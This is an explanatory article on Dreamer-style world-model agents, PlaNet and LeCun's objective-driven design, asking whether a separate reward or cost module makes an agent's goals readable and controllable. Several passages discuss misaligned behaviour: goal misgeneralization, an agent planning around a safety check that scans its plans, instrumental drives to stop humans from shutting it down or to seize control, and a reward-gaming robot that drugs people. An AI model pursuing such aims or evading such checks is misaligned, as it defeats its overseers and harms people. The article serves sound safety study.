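# Do actors trained in imagination bring back implicit goals? Dreamer-style agents and the limits of an explicit objective

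## How an actor trained in imagination replaces planning

Dreamer is a family of artificial agents that learn a predictive model of their environment and then practise inside it. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version. The practice trains a neural network called the actor, which maps the agent's current situation directly to an action. After training, the actor chooses actions without comparing possible futures. PlaNet, an earlier agent from the same research group, compared thousands of possible futures before every action. Both agents have a separate component that predicts reward, but only PlaNet uses it to choose actions. This difference matters to anyone who hopes to identify such an agent's goals by inspecting its internals.

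PlaNet and Dreamer both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. In one standard test task, for instance, a simulated cup has to catch a ball, and the agent earns nothing until the ball is in the cup. A policy is any rule that turns the agent's situation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Training aims at a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

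return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The first Dreamer used 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A model-free agent improves its policy, or its estimates of future reward, directly from experience. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, and uses the predictions to behave better. The model-based approach is attractive mainly because it needs less data. On 20 simulated control tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, Dreamer averaged 823 after 5 million steps in the environment, while D4PG, the best model-free agent in the comparison, averaged 786 after 100 million.

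### The parts of the agent

The inputs are camera images, each 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. An encoder and a recurrent memory of what came before compress these images into a latent state, an internal description of the situation. In PlaNet, the latent state has 230 numbers. Memory makes up 200 of them, and the network draws the other 30 at random from a distribution it has predicted, which lets it represent uncertainty. A dynamics model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state without seeing the next image. A reward head takes a latent state and predicts the reward the environment would give there. A decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state, mainly to provide a training signal for the other parts. These parts make up the world model.

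In both agents, the reward head is a small network that learns from recorded rewards, so it can be wrong about situations unlike those in the recordings.

Dreamer adds two networks to these components, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates the expected total future reward from a given latent state if the actor keeps choosing the actions.

### One decision by PlaNet

PlaNet's planner uses a search procedure called the cross-entropy method. With the settings in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), it makes each decision as follows.

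1. The encoder and the memory produce the current latent state.
2. The planner draws 1,000 candidate sequences of 12 actions each, at first from a bell curve centred on zero.
3. The dynamics model carries each candidate forward from the current latent state, and the reward head scores every predicted state along the way. The candidate's score is the sum.
4. The planner keeps the 100 candidates with the highest sums and refits the bell curve to them.
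5. It draws again from the new curve and repeats the scoring and refitting, for ten rounds in all.
6. The agent executes the average first action of the last round's best candidates. It throws the rest of the plan away and starts from scratch at the next observation.

That comes to 10,000 imagined sequences and about 120,000 predicted steps for one action. The executed action is an average and may not exactly match any candidate, so PlaNet only approximates the best plan under its own model. Still, it ranks candidates only by predicted reward, with no policy network or critic to influence the choice. Hafner (2019) pointed out in *Introducing PlaNet* that the agent therefore benefits immediately from an improved model. Likewise, if the reward head is replaced, PlaNet chooses its very next action using the new scores.

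### One decision by Dreamer

The first Dreamer keeps PlaNet's world model and drops the search. The encoder and the memory still produce the latent state. The actor, a network with three layers of 300 units, reads that state and outputs a distribution over actions, and the agent takes the most probable one. While collecting training data, the agent also adds some random noise to explore. The actor runs once for each new image.

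| Component | What it does | Active when PlaNet chooses | Active when a trained Dreamer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and recurrent memory | Produce the latent state | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction of the next latent state | Carries imagined sequences forward | Yes | No |
| Reward head | Scores predicted states | Yes | No |
| Decoder | Reconstructs images | No | No |
| Actor | Outputs an action | Does not exist | Yes |
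| Critic | Estimates long-run reward | Does not exist | No |

The last column assumes a trained agent that is no longer learning. Deleting its reward head, critic and decoder would not change its behavior.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains that the dynamics model's recurrent update, which carries memory from one step to the next, still runs during real interaction. Only the part that predicts the next state without an image is unused. The reward head also affects what the actor reads, because its errors during training help shape the encoder. The latent state is therefore partly one that makes reward easy to predict, so information about reward is likely to reach the actor. How the actor uses that information depends on its own weights.

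### How the actor learns

Those weights come from a loop that begins with five episodes of random actions. The agent first fits its world model to batches of recorded experience, each containing 50 sequences of 50 steps. It then holds the world model fixed and imagines a trajectory from each of the batch's 2,500 recorded steps. The actor picks an action, the dynamics model predicts the next latent state, and this repeats for 15 steps. The reward head scores each imagined state, and the critic estimates the rewards beyond the fifteenth.

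Every link in this chain is a neural network, so the training procedure can calculate how a slight change in an action would alter the later predicted rewards and values. It adjusts the actor's weights to raise them (later versions of Dreamer changed the terms of this objective). Meanwhile, the critic learns to match the imagined outcomes. After 100 of these updates, the actor plays one episode in the real environment. The training procedure adds the recording to the stored experience and repeats the loop.

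The reward head affects the finished agent's behaviour only through these updates. It scored imagined actions, and the updates used those scores to adjust the weights of the actor, which now chooses actions without the reward head.

Dreamer trains its actor directly on imagined returns instead of training it to copy a planner. The conference slides for PlaNet, *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2019), had listed distilling the planner, which means training a policy to imitate the planner's choices, as a way to save computation. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber had already trained a simple controller inside a learned model in 2018, though in separate stages rather than one continuing loop.

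### Why the search was dropped

Hafner and colleagues thought planning at every step took too much computation (see the figures above) and didn't look far enough ahead. In *Introducing Dreamer*, Hafner (2020) described the new agent as avoiding this computationally intensive search by "decoupling planning and acting". On one graphics processor, Dreamer took about 3 hours to train per million environment steps, compared with 11 for PlaNet.

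A subtler problem is that a planner that adds up rewards over 12 steps ignores any rewards after the twelfth. If no candidate sequence gets the ball into the cup in that time, they all score about the same and the search has little basis for choosing among them. Looking further ahead doesn't reliably fix this. When Hafner and colleagues ran the planner on the true simulator of a running-cheetah task, six steps were too few, about eight worked best, and much longer horizons did worse because there were too many sequences to search. The results in *Dream to Control* are consistent with this. PlaNet scored close to Dreamer at making a simulated walker walk (945 against 962), which mostly requires quick reactions, but failed almost completely at swinging up a pendulum (3 against 833).

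Some of that gap comes instead from how long each action lasted. For the comparison, Hafner and colleagues made every action last two simulator steps on all tasks, whereas in the PlaNet paper the number ranged from two to eight depending on the task. When actions last longer, a plan with the same number of actions reaches further into the future. PlaNet scored 821 at swinging up a pole on a cart in its own paper and 313 in the rerun.

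The two complaints, the short horizon and the computation that search requires, have different remedies. The critic lets an agent account for rewards beyond the horizon. When Hafner and colleagues trained an actor without one, using only the rewards inside the horizon, it was also shortsighted. A planner can use a critic too. The PlaNet paper proposed adding one, and MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plays board games and Atari games, uses learned value estimates to search a tree of imagined futures. So the reason to stop using the reward head to choose actions was the computation, not the short horizon.

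### Planning beforehand and planning on the spot

Dreamer is often said to act without planning, which is true in one sense of the word. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) defines planning as any procedure that takes a model and a policy and returns a policy that is better according to the model. Decision-time planning does this for the agent's current state, outputs a single action, and usually discards its calculations afterwards. Background planning improves something stored, across many states and well before the agent meets them, so the agent can then act by quickly querying what is stored. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives PlaNet and MuZero as the notable examples of decision-time planning. Dreamer instead plans in the background, during its sessions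 of imagination.

Papers use the term "planning" differently. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately excludes background planning from what it calls planning. The survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that optimize afresh at each decision from methods that amortize imagination into a policy, optimizing in advance and storing the result in a network's weights.

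Dreamer's learning is model-based, but its actor has the same form as a model-free policy, taking in a state and outputting an action. Anything that can go wrong with the goals of a model-free policy could therefore conceivably go wrong with Dreamer's actor too.

World models are now used both to train policies in imagination and to plan at decision time. The third Dreamer, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), handled more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration. Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), still finishes its policy by training it in imagination. The method has also spread to robotics. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a system that refines vision-language-action policies, which turn images and instructions into movements, inside a model that predicts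 future frames and whether the task succeeded. For planning at decision time, *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) trains an agent to generate images of what its actions would lead to and use them to revise its plan before it acts. A single network proposes the actions, predicts the results and reasons about them, so an agent can imagine outcomes at decision time without a separate reward head that someone could read.

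### Two questions about the agent's goals

An outsider who wants to know what PlaNet will pursue can look at its reward head, which ranks the options at every step. If the reward head ranks them badly, the planner will choose badly too, but the error is in a component that the outsider can examine and test. Any design with a separate objective has this advantage, including the architecture proposed by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in which a cost module scores predicted states.

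Dreamer also has a reward head, and it is just as open to examination. But the actor chooses the actions, and no part of its weights is labelled as a goal. Does the actor have goals of its own, stored implicitly in those weights? Can someone who examines the reward head still predict what the agent will pursue?

Even if the answer to the first question is yes, the second remains open, because the actor's implicit goals might agree with the reward head in the states the agent is likely to reach. The actor can also disagree with the reward head without having a rival goal. An actor that pursues roughly the right goal may still miss the best available action because a network of limited size gives imprecise outputs, a shortfall known as the amortization gap.

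The more worrying possibility is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. In an ordinary failure, the agent no longer does anything well. A robot that learned to fetch a ball in rooms where the ball always lay by the door might walk past the ball to the door in a new room.

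## The claim that a separate objective makes an agent's goals readable

If a robot chose every movement using one component that specified its goal, nobody would have to guess from its behaviour whether it was trying to reach the ball or the door. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has argued for years that AI systems should work roughly this way. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes such a design at length. It is a position paper with no working agent, and LeCun wrote that almost all of its ideas had appeared elsewhere. The paper proposes a way to combine them, with everything the agent is supposed to seek or avoid specified in one place.

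### The cost module and the parts around it

That place is the cost module. It takes a description of a situation, either the present one or one that the agent's world model has predicted, and computes a single number, which LeCun calls energy and likens to discomfort. The agent's overall aim is to stay in states where the number is low. Minimizing a cost is the same as maximizing a reward with the sign flipped, so the cost module does for this agent what the reward head does for PlaNet. For a state s, it adds up two kinds of terms:

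C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

The designers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, IC. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for excessive force on its body, dangerous heat and a low battery, along with drives such as curiosity and a liking for human company. He wants these terms to stay fixed during training to prevent a gradual drift towards bad behaviour.

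TC is the critic, which learns to predict later intrinsic costs from earlier states, using the past states and the cost at each moment stored in the agent's memory. Like Dreamer's critic, it lets the agent consider the distant future without simulating all of it.

Another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v for the current task. It can give more weight to the agent's battery level at one time and to standing upright at another. It also adjusts the perception module, the world model and the actor.

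LeCun uses "actor" more broadly than Hafner does. LeCun's actor contains an optimizer, which searches for good sequences of actions, and a policy module, which outputs an action directly. Only the policy module corresponds to the actor in Dreamer.

### Two ways to choose an action

The agent can use either part of its actor. The slower procedure, which LeCun calls Mode-2 after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 2", works as follows.

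1. The perception module estimates the current state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, going back through the simulation and scoring as often as necessary.
6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and begins again with a new observation.

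This is close to PlaNet's loop. PlaNet improves its candidate action sequences by sampling and refitting, whereas LeCun would prefer to calculate how a slight change in each action would alter the total cost, then adjust the actions to lower it. Where the cost changes abruptly, LeCun allows for other methods, such as tree search.

In Mode-1, the policy module A takes the estimated state s and outputs an action, a = A(s). LeCun states that neither the world model nor the cost plays any part in choosing the action. The agent still computes the energy of its current state and stores it in memory.

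LeCun includes Mode-1 because planning in Mode-2 occupies the agent's only world model, so the agent can plan for only one task at a time. Several policy modules can run at once, each for its own set of tasks. To train one, the agent solves a task in Mode-2, and the training procedure then adjusts the policy module to reduce the difference between its outputs and the planner's actions. LeCun describes the result as "amortized inference" and compares it to compiling a skill. The trained module can then act alone or supply an initial plan for the planner to improve.

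This is distillation, and it leaves the policy module, if anything, further from the objective than Dreamer's actor, because the module never receives a cost during training, only the actions that the cost helped to select. Researchers already amortize planning in world models of the type LeCun favours. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that makes 20 predictions per plan, compared with 45,000 for their search planner. The controller still runs the world model before acting.

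### Safety "by design"

LeCun presents the separate objective as a safety feature as well as a route to more capable machines. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, is a common way to make chatbots behave acceptably. LeCun described the alternative, "objective-driven AI", in a LinkedIn post in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he proposed wiring AI systems so that they can only take actions that serve specific goals, within guardrails. His examples of guardrails included subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not running people over.

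LeCun has since founded AMI Labs, which advertises systems that are "controllable and safe" and plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". The public case for them relies heavily on prediction. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reported his warning that it might be dangerous for a system to act without being able to predict the consequences. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discussed how an agent with a world model could work out actions from a target state that someone specifies. LeCun called this kind of search for an answer to a new problem "absolutely crucial".

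At an event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun responded to recent cyberattacks involving AI agents by arguing that future objective-driven systems could evaluate safety constraints before they act. He conceded that building such systems would not be simple but considered it an engineering problem, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制*, 2026).

All of this describes an agent in Mode-2, where a planner can reject a sequence of actions because a guardrail term raises its cost too much. But the 2022 design also includes Mode-1, in which the agent can act without first scoring the action. LeCun's requirement that the intrinsic cost never change doesn't prevent this, and it doesn't keep the policy module fixed, because that module is a trained network. The case for safety by design therefore depends on how often the agent plans, and because planning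 takes more computation, its builders always have a reason to make it plan less.

### The case for transparency

Soon after LeCun's paper appeared, a forum post, *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, examined what the design would mean for AI safety. It concluded that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, would become much easier. Because the agent plans explicitly and its world model only predicts, the post argued, anyone who can decode the predicted states can see what the agent is about to do. It described such decoding as feasible with methods that trace what small groups of units in a network compute.

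The post also proposed a safeguard based on this, in which a separate check would search the agent's plan for catastrophic states before it acted and block the action if it found any. The post acknowledged that a powerful enough agent might learn to anticipate the check and plan around it, but argued that the defenders would still have a big advantage. The safety gained would depend on how carefully the operators checked the agent's plans and how far ahead they let it plan. The post predicted that thorough checking would require more resources as agents grew more capable.

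The same post adds the caveat that if one training signal adjusts all the modules together, the world model or the configurator might begin to learn an implicit policy. The world model's predictions would then no longer simply describe what follows from an action. They might also steer the planner towards some actions and away from others, which a person reading the plan would not see. One commenter pointed out that LeCun's paper never says the modules would train together. The reply accepted the correction but expressed doubt that the configurator could learn to adjust the other modules without some phase of joint adaptation.

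In the first version of Dreamer, by contrast, the world model stays fixed while the actor learns, so the actor's training doesn't push a policy into the predictions. The agent still has a policy in its weights, because the design includes one. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the world model, which describes what will happen, from the planner, which chooses actions to serve an objective. It finds that this distinction survives in Dreamer-style agents even though they train both parts, but it counts a learned policy as a kind of planner, alongside search. An agent can therefore keep predicting and choosing separate without using its reward head to choose.

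Other commenters questioned how useful the transparency would be. One wrote that the agent would still be a pile of vectors produced by training, and that people might not understand what the cost function meant in terms of the model's own concepts. Another thought interpretability looked "extraordinarily hard if not impossible" in LeCun's approach, but worse in the alternatives.

The best defence among the replies was narrower than the original post. It held that a planning agent is easier to interpret than a model-free one because each action has a clear causal explanation, which is that the agent predicted a particular low-cost state. That state may be hard to decode, but decoding it should be much easier than inferring an agent's aims from a policy network's activations. The reply added that the model and actor must remain distinct throughout training, which LeCun assumes without defending.

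Anyone who makes that defence has to accept much of the objection in Dreamer's case. When a trained Dreamer acts, an investigator can't point to a predicted low-cost state as the reason and has to work with the policy network's activations instead.

### Byrnes's objection to the cost itself

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-inspired AI designs, argues that the hardest problem would remain even if the agent always planned and every module did only its stated job. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he points out that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost.

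Some of LeCun's suggested drives look harmful from the start. An agent with a cost for low battery charge has a reason to prevent humans from leaving it uncharged, for example by gaining control over its surroundings. Costs for pain and boredom give it similar reasons. Researchers call it instrumental convergence when very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Byrnes thinks deleting those three drives wouldn't solve the problem, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell have the same effect.

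LeCun hopes to balance such drives with social ones but describes these in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guessed at an implementation. People would watch video from the robot's camera and score it from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are joyful, whether one of them is praising the robot, and whether one is in pain. A neural network would learn to predict a weighted average of the scores. The designers would then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes imagined a robot that could earn nearly perfect scores by strapping people to beds and keeping them on morphine and heroin drips, so that they thank it in their delirium.

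Byrnes identified two places where the agent's motivation could differ from what its designers intended. The scoring network has to score scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to estimate the intrinsic cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Searching for low-cost plans makes both problems worse. If the critic wrongly estimates a very low cost for some strange plan, a planner that minimizes cost will tend to find it.

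A commenter replied that the intrinsic cost would probably take the world model's internal variables as input instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the scoring network with unfamiliar scenes, but thought it could make labelling much harder, because people would have to label internal states that they might not be able to interpret. The way the world model represents scenes would also keep changing as it learned, while the intrinsic cost was supposed to stay fixed. Another commenter suggested training separate networks to translate the states into text, but did not know how to train them alongside the critic.

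Byrnes is much less worried about hidden optimizers, meaning trained components that search for ways to reach aims of their own. In the comments on the earlier post, Byrnes was moderately optimistic that a world model could remain only a world model, because designers can tailor its structure and learning algorithm narrowly to that job. Others there argued about whether training would favour a hidden optimizer. One thought it unlikely in a system that already has a planner, since a second one would bring little benefit. The reply was that optimizing may help any module do its own job. Nobody in the discussion had experiments to settle this.

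In the comments under the later post, Byrnes again judged such failures unlikely in model-based agents and thought designers could guard against them, though much would depend on the details. The example was a world model that conceals a complete planning agent. A commenter then raised two less exotic possibilities. The critic might fail to learn the right values, or the actor might learn to maximize something other than the critic's output. The actor could fail this way just because training shaped its policy imperfectly, without any hidden planner or scheming, so Byrnes's optimism about world models doesn't address the problem. This failure matters more in Dreamer than in a planning agent, because Dreamer has no later step that compares the actor's choice with alternatives.

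### Location, content and control

The claim that a separate objective makes an agent's goals readable combines three claims that can be true or false independently:

- Location: an outsider can point to the component that scores outcomes.
- Content: an outsider can understand what that component scores well or badly, including in unfamiliar situations.
- Control: that component determines what the agent does.

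An explicit objective has a known location whether or not the agent plans. The cost module sits in the same place when LeCun's agent reacts (Mode-1) and when it plans (Mode-2), and a trained Dreamer still has its reward head unless someone deletes it. Knowing the location is useful. Byrnes told a sceptical commenter that even if the world model and the critic are both a mess of uninterpretable numbers, it helps to know where each one is, what role it plays and how it learns, because that knowledge opens up different interventions. In LeCun's design, an outsider must also find the configurator's current weights, because the same cost terms with different weights can make for a very different agent.

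How easy an objective's content is to understand doesn't depend on planning either. In any agent, a hand-written term for battery charge is easy to understand and a neural network that scores human happiness is hard to understand. PlaNet and Dreamer both learn their reward heads from data, so both have this problem, and LeCun's planner would have it with its critic. Planning may even make a misunderstood objective more harmful, because a planner searches for high scores when it acts and can find mistaken ones. Dreamer's actor also learns to seek high scores, but it does so during training, on states that its world model imagines.

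When an agent bypasses its planner, editing its objective no longer directly controls what it does. Suppose a delivery robot's objective puts too low a cost on bumping into people, and an engineer raises it. In Mode-2 the robot's next plan takes the new cost into account, but in Mode-1 the robot keeps bumping into people until someone retrains its policy module or adjusts it through the configurator. Similarly, editing the reward head of a Dreamer agent that has stopped learning doesn't change how its actor behaves. An engineer who reads the reward head learns what the actor was trained to achieve, which is good evidence about its behaviour in familiar situations and weaker evidence elsewhere.

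LeCun argues in his 2022 paper that designers should specify an objective instead of programming a behaviour, because unexpected conditions can make a fixed behaviour useless, while an agent with an objective can find a new way to satisfy it. A compiled policy loses some of that flexibility. It is less rigid than a hand-written program because a neural network can generalize, but it no longer uses the objective to work out what to do in each new situation.

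In one intermediate case, the policy module only drafts a plan for the optimizer to improve. The optimizer still uses the cost to choose among the sequences it examines, but the draft can influence which sequences those are. An optimizer that starts from a poor draft and follows the cost gradient downhill may settle on the nearest decent plan and never reach a much better one.

Bypassing the planner doesn't rule out checking an agent's actions in advance either. LeCun notes that the policy module and the world model can produce a whole sequence by alternately choosing an action and predicting the next state. Dreamer does this throughout its training. An operator could have a trained Dreamer do it again before each real action and let the reward head, or a separate safety check, score the predicted states. One imagined sequence of 15 steps would take far less computation than PlaNet's 120,000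 predicted steps per action. It would show where the actor was likely to take the agent and could reveal a mismatch between the actor's choices and the reward head's scores before any harm was done, but it wouldn't explain why the actor chose those actions. The check would also be only as good as the world model's predictions, which are least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where an operator would most want the warning.

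## What the actor is scored on in Dreamer, from version 1 to version 4

A Dreamer agent's reward head is easy to find, but it supplies only part of the score that the actor learns to raise. Danijar Hafner and various co-authors published four versions of the agent between 2019 and 2025, each with a formula for this score. In all four, much of the score comes from the critic, and from the second version on, the formula also includes a term unrelated to reward.

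### The first Dreamer's objective

Call the recorded latent state where imagination starts s₀, and the 15 imagined states after it s₁ to s₁₅. The reward head gives each state a predicted reward r, and the critic gives it a value v. One way to score s₀ is to add up k predicted rewards and let the critic estimate everything after them:

V⁽ᵏ⁾ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏv(sₖ)

With a small k the score depends heavily on the critic, which knows nothing at the start of training. With a large k it depends on a long chain of imagined steps, where chance and errors accumulate. Hafner and colleagues averaged the estimates for every k up to the horizon H instead of choosing one. The result is called the λ-return:

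V^λ = (1 − λ)(V⁽¹⁾ + λV⁽²⁾ + … + λᴴ⁻²V⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾) + λᴴ⁻¹V⁽ᴴ⁾

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1, and higher values favour the longer estimates. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, the next two versions, use 0.95.

In a hypothetical example from the cup-and-ball task, the agent imagines three steps, with a discount γ of 0.99 and λ of 0.95. The ball is outside the cup in s₀ and s₁ and inside it in s₂, so the predicted rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The half-trained critic gives s₁, s₂ and s₃ the values 6, 7 and 8.

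| Rewards counted before the critic takes over | Calculation | Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.99 × 6 | 5.94 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 + 0 + 0.99² × 7 | 6.86 | 0.0475 |
| 3 | 0 + 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.99³ × 8 | 8.74 | 0.9025 |

The weighted average is 8.51, of which 0.88 comes directly from the reward head and 7.63 from the critic. If the reward head predicted no reward for the ball in the cup, the score would drop to 7.63. If the critic overestimated the value of s₃ by 4 points, the score would rise to about 12. In this example, the critic's error changes the score about four times as much as missing the only reward.

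Including all 15 steps makes little difference. For an agent that earns 1 point at every step indefinitely, the reward head directly supplies about 10% of the λ-return at these settings, and about 3% with DreamerV3's discount of 0.997.

The first Dreamer trains its actor to maximize the expected sum of λ-returns over all the states in an imagined trajectory. It trains the critic to match the same λ-returns, which include the critic's own predictions. In this version the critic learns about reward only from the reward head, so one can think of it as extrapolating the reward head's predictions over a long horizon, with errors of its own.

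The discount also affects what the agent prefers, so two agents with identical reward heads can make different choices. Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 10 points in 300 steps. With a discount of 0.99, the later reward is worth about 0.5 points now, so the agent should take the 1 point. With a discount of 0.997, it is worth about 4, so the agent should wait.

### DreamerV2 and DreamerV3

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, adapted the agent to Atari games, where the actions are button presses. The first Dreamer improves its actor by calculating how a slight change in an action would alter the score, which is awkward when an action can't change slightly. DreamerV2 can use an older method called Reinforce. The actor samples an action, and the training procedure compares the resulting λ-return with the value that the critic had predicted.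 The difference is called the advantage. If it is positive, the action becomes more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. For each imagined state, DreamerV2 maximizes

ρ · (V^λ − v(s)) · ln π(a|s) + (1 − ρ) · V^λ + η · H

where π(a|s) is the probability that the actor gives to the sampled action. The advantage counts as a fixed number here, so the actor can't raise its score by changing the critic. Hafner and colleagues set ρ to 1 for Atari, which leaves only Reinforce, and to 0 for continuous control, which leaves only the first Dreamer's method.

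The last term is new and encourages exploration. H is the entropy of the actor's choice, which measures how evenly the actor spreads its probabilities, and η sets the size of the bonus for higher entropy (0.001 for Atari, 0.0001 for continuous control).

An actor's behaviour depends on how it is trained to maximise the objective, as well as on the objective itself. In an earlier version of DreamerV2 that mixed both methods on Atari, removing Reinforce made the agent worse at 44 of 55 games, even though the λ-return was calculated the same way. Its median score fell from 1.64 to 0.69, on a scale where 1 is a professional player. This isn't evidence that the weaker actors had other goals, since they may just have learned less.

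*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025 under a slightly different title, uses Reinforce for every kind of action. DreamerV3 has to work on very different tasks with the same settings, and an entropy bonus that suits a game scored in thousands would swamp one scored in single points. The training procedure therefore divides each advantage by S, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns:

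(V^λ − v(s)) / max(1, S) · ln π(a|s) + η · H

DreamerV3 never scales small returns up, because with sparse rewards that would mostly amplify noise. The entropy bonus has a weight η of 0.0003, so one unit of entropy is worth 0.03 points of reward when returns range over 100 points, and 0.0003 when the range is 1 or less. The bonus should rarely outweigh a clear difference in predicted reward. It matters most when the reward head and the critic give several actions about the same value, where it favours choosing among them at random. Some of that randomness remains in the trained agent, because DreamerV3 samples its actions from the actor's probabilities. For discrete actions, those probabilities are a mixture of 99% the network's output and 1% a uniform distribution.

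DreamerV3 also trains the critic on recorded trajectories with their real rewards, at 0.3 times the weight of the imagined ones. The stated purpose is to improve the critic's estimates where rewards are hard to predict, and it probably does. But information about reward can now reach the actor through the critic without passing through the reward head, so someone who inspects only the reward head will miss it.

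### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the real game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* divides this training into three phases.

1. A large transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict video from past frames and actions.
2. The designers insert extra inputs, called agent tokens, that tell the transformer which of 20 tasks to pursue, such as mining iron ore. From the transformer's output for these tokens, one small network (the policy head) learns to predict what the human players did, and another (the reward head) learns to predict the reward. The transformer continues to train along with them.
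3. The designers add a value head, which is Dreamer 4's critic, and train the policy head in imagination. Only the policy and value heads change in this phase. The transformer and the reward head stay frozen.

The third phase replaces Reinforce with a method called PMPO, which uses only the sign of the advantage. An action that turns out slightly better than the critic expected gets the same push as one that turns out far better. This saves the designers from having to scale rewards across tasks. It also means that the size of a predicted reward affects the policy only by moving returns above or below the critic's estimates. The objective is

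½ · (average ln π(a|s) over positive advantages) − ½ · (average ln π(a|s) over negative advantages) − 0.3 · KL(π ‖ π_prior)

The last term replaces the entropy bonus. KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π_prior, a frozen copy of the policy head from the second phase. Because that copy imitates human players, the term penalises the actor for behaving unlike them, even if the reward head scores the new behaviour higher.

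Most of what Dreamer 4 does early in a game comes from imitation. Across 1,000 test episodes, the agent made a stone pickaxe 89.4% of the time before imagination training and 90.1% after it. Imagination training, the third phase, made more difference later in the game, raising the success rate for making an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and for finding a diamond from 0% to 0.7%. An outsider can therefore learn something from the reward head about how the final agent differs from the cloned one, but much less about the habits the agent learned by imitating people.

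| | Dreamer (2019) | DreamerV2 (2020) | DreamerV3 (2023) | Dreamer 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the actor improves | Follows the score's slope through the world model | Reinforce for Atari, slope for continuous control | Reinforce | Sign of the advantage only |
| Term besides reward | None | Entropy bonus | Entropy bonus | Pull towards a cloned policy |
| Scaling of returns | None | None | Divides by their range if above 1 | Unnecessary |
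| Discount | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

### What sharing a transformer does to the objective

In the first three versions, the reward head and the actor are separate networks that take the same latent state as input. Reward prediction helps shape that state, though perhaps only slightly. When Hafner and colleagues stopped DreamerV2's reward-prediction errors from influencing the latent state, performance fell on 22 Atari games, rose on 15 and stayed about the same on 18. When they did the same with image-reconstruction errors, performance fell on 51 of the 55 games.

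Dreamer 4's policy, reward and value heads are small networks on top of one transformer, whose dynamics part has 1.6 billion parameters. Before the reward or policy head runs, the transformer has already done much of the work of recognizing that a frame shows a freshly mined diamond. The second phase trains the agent tokens' output for both imitation and reward prediction, so the reward head may use features that formed because they helped predict what people do. An investigator can't study the reward head alone because its input has no meaning without the transformer, and changing the transformer to see how predicted reward responds could also change the policy.

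In Dreamer 4, the agent tokens can draw on the image and action inputs, but no information flows back, so the current task can't directly influence what the world model predicts. Otherwise, a model given the task of mining diamonds might start to predict diamonds. Freezing the transformer and the reward head in the third training phase also prevents the actor's training from changing the objective it is scored on.

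Training the whole transformer during imagination, an option in the same paper, removes that protection. It brings a small improvement but takes more computation, and the designers have to keep training the transformer on video, imitation and reward so that it doesn't lose those abilities. This is close to the worrying situation described in the forum post on LeCun's design, where one training signal adjusts every module. Dreamer 4 still has a distinct reward head, though it is more a separate output than a separate module, and engineers could replace it before another round of imagination training.

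### A reward head can miss the reward

Dreamer's reward head learns from recorded examples, so it can fail to learn about rare events. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) plotted DreamerV3's predicted rewards against the real ones on tasks where large rewards were rare, and found that the reward head failed to predict many of them. In Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, it failed to predict most kinds of reward at all.

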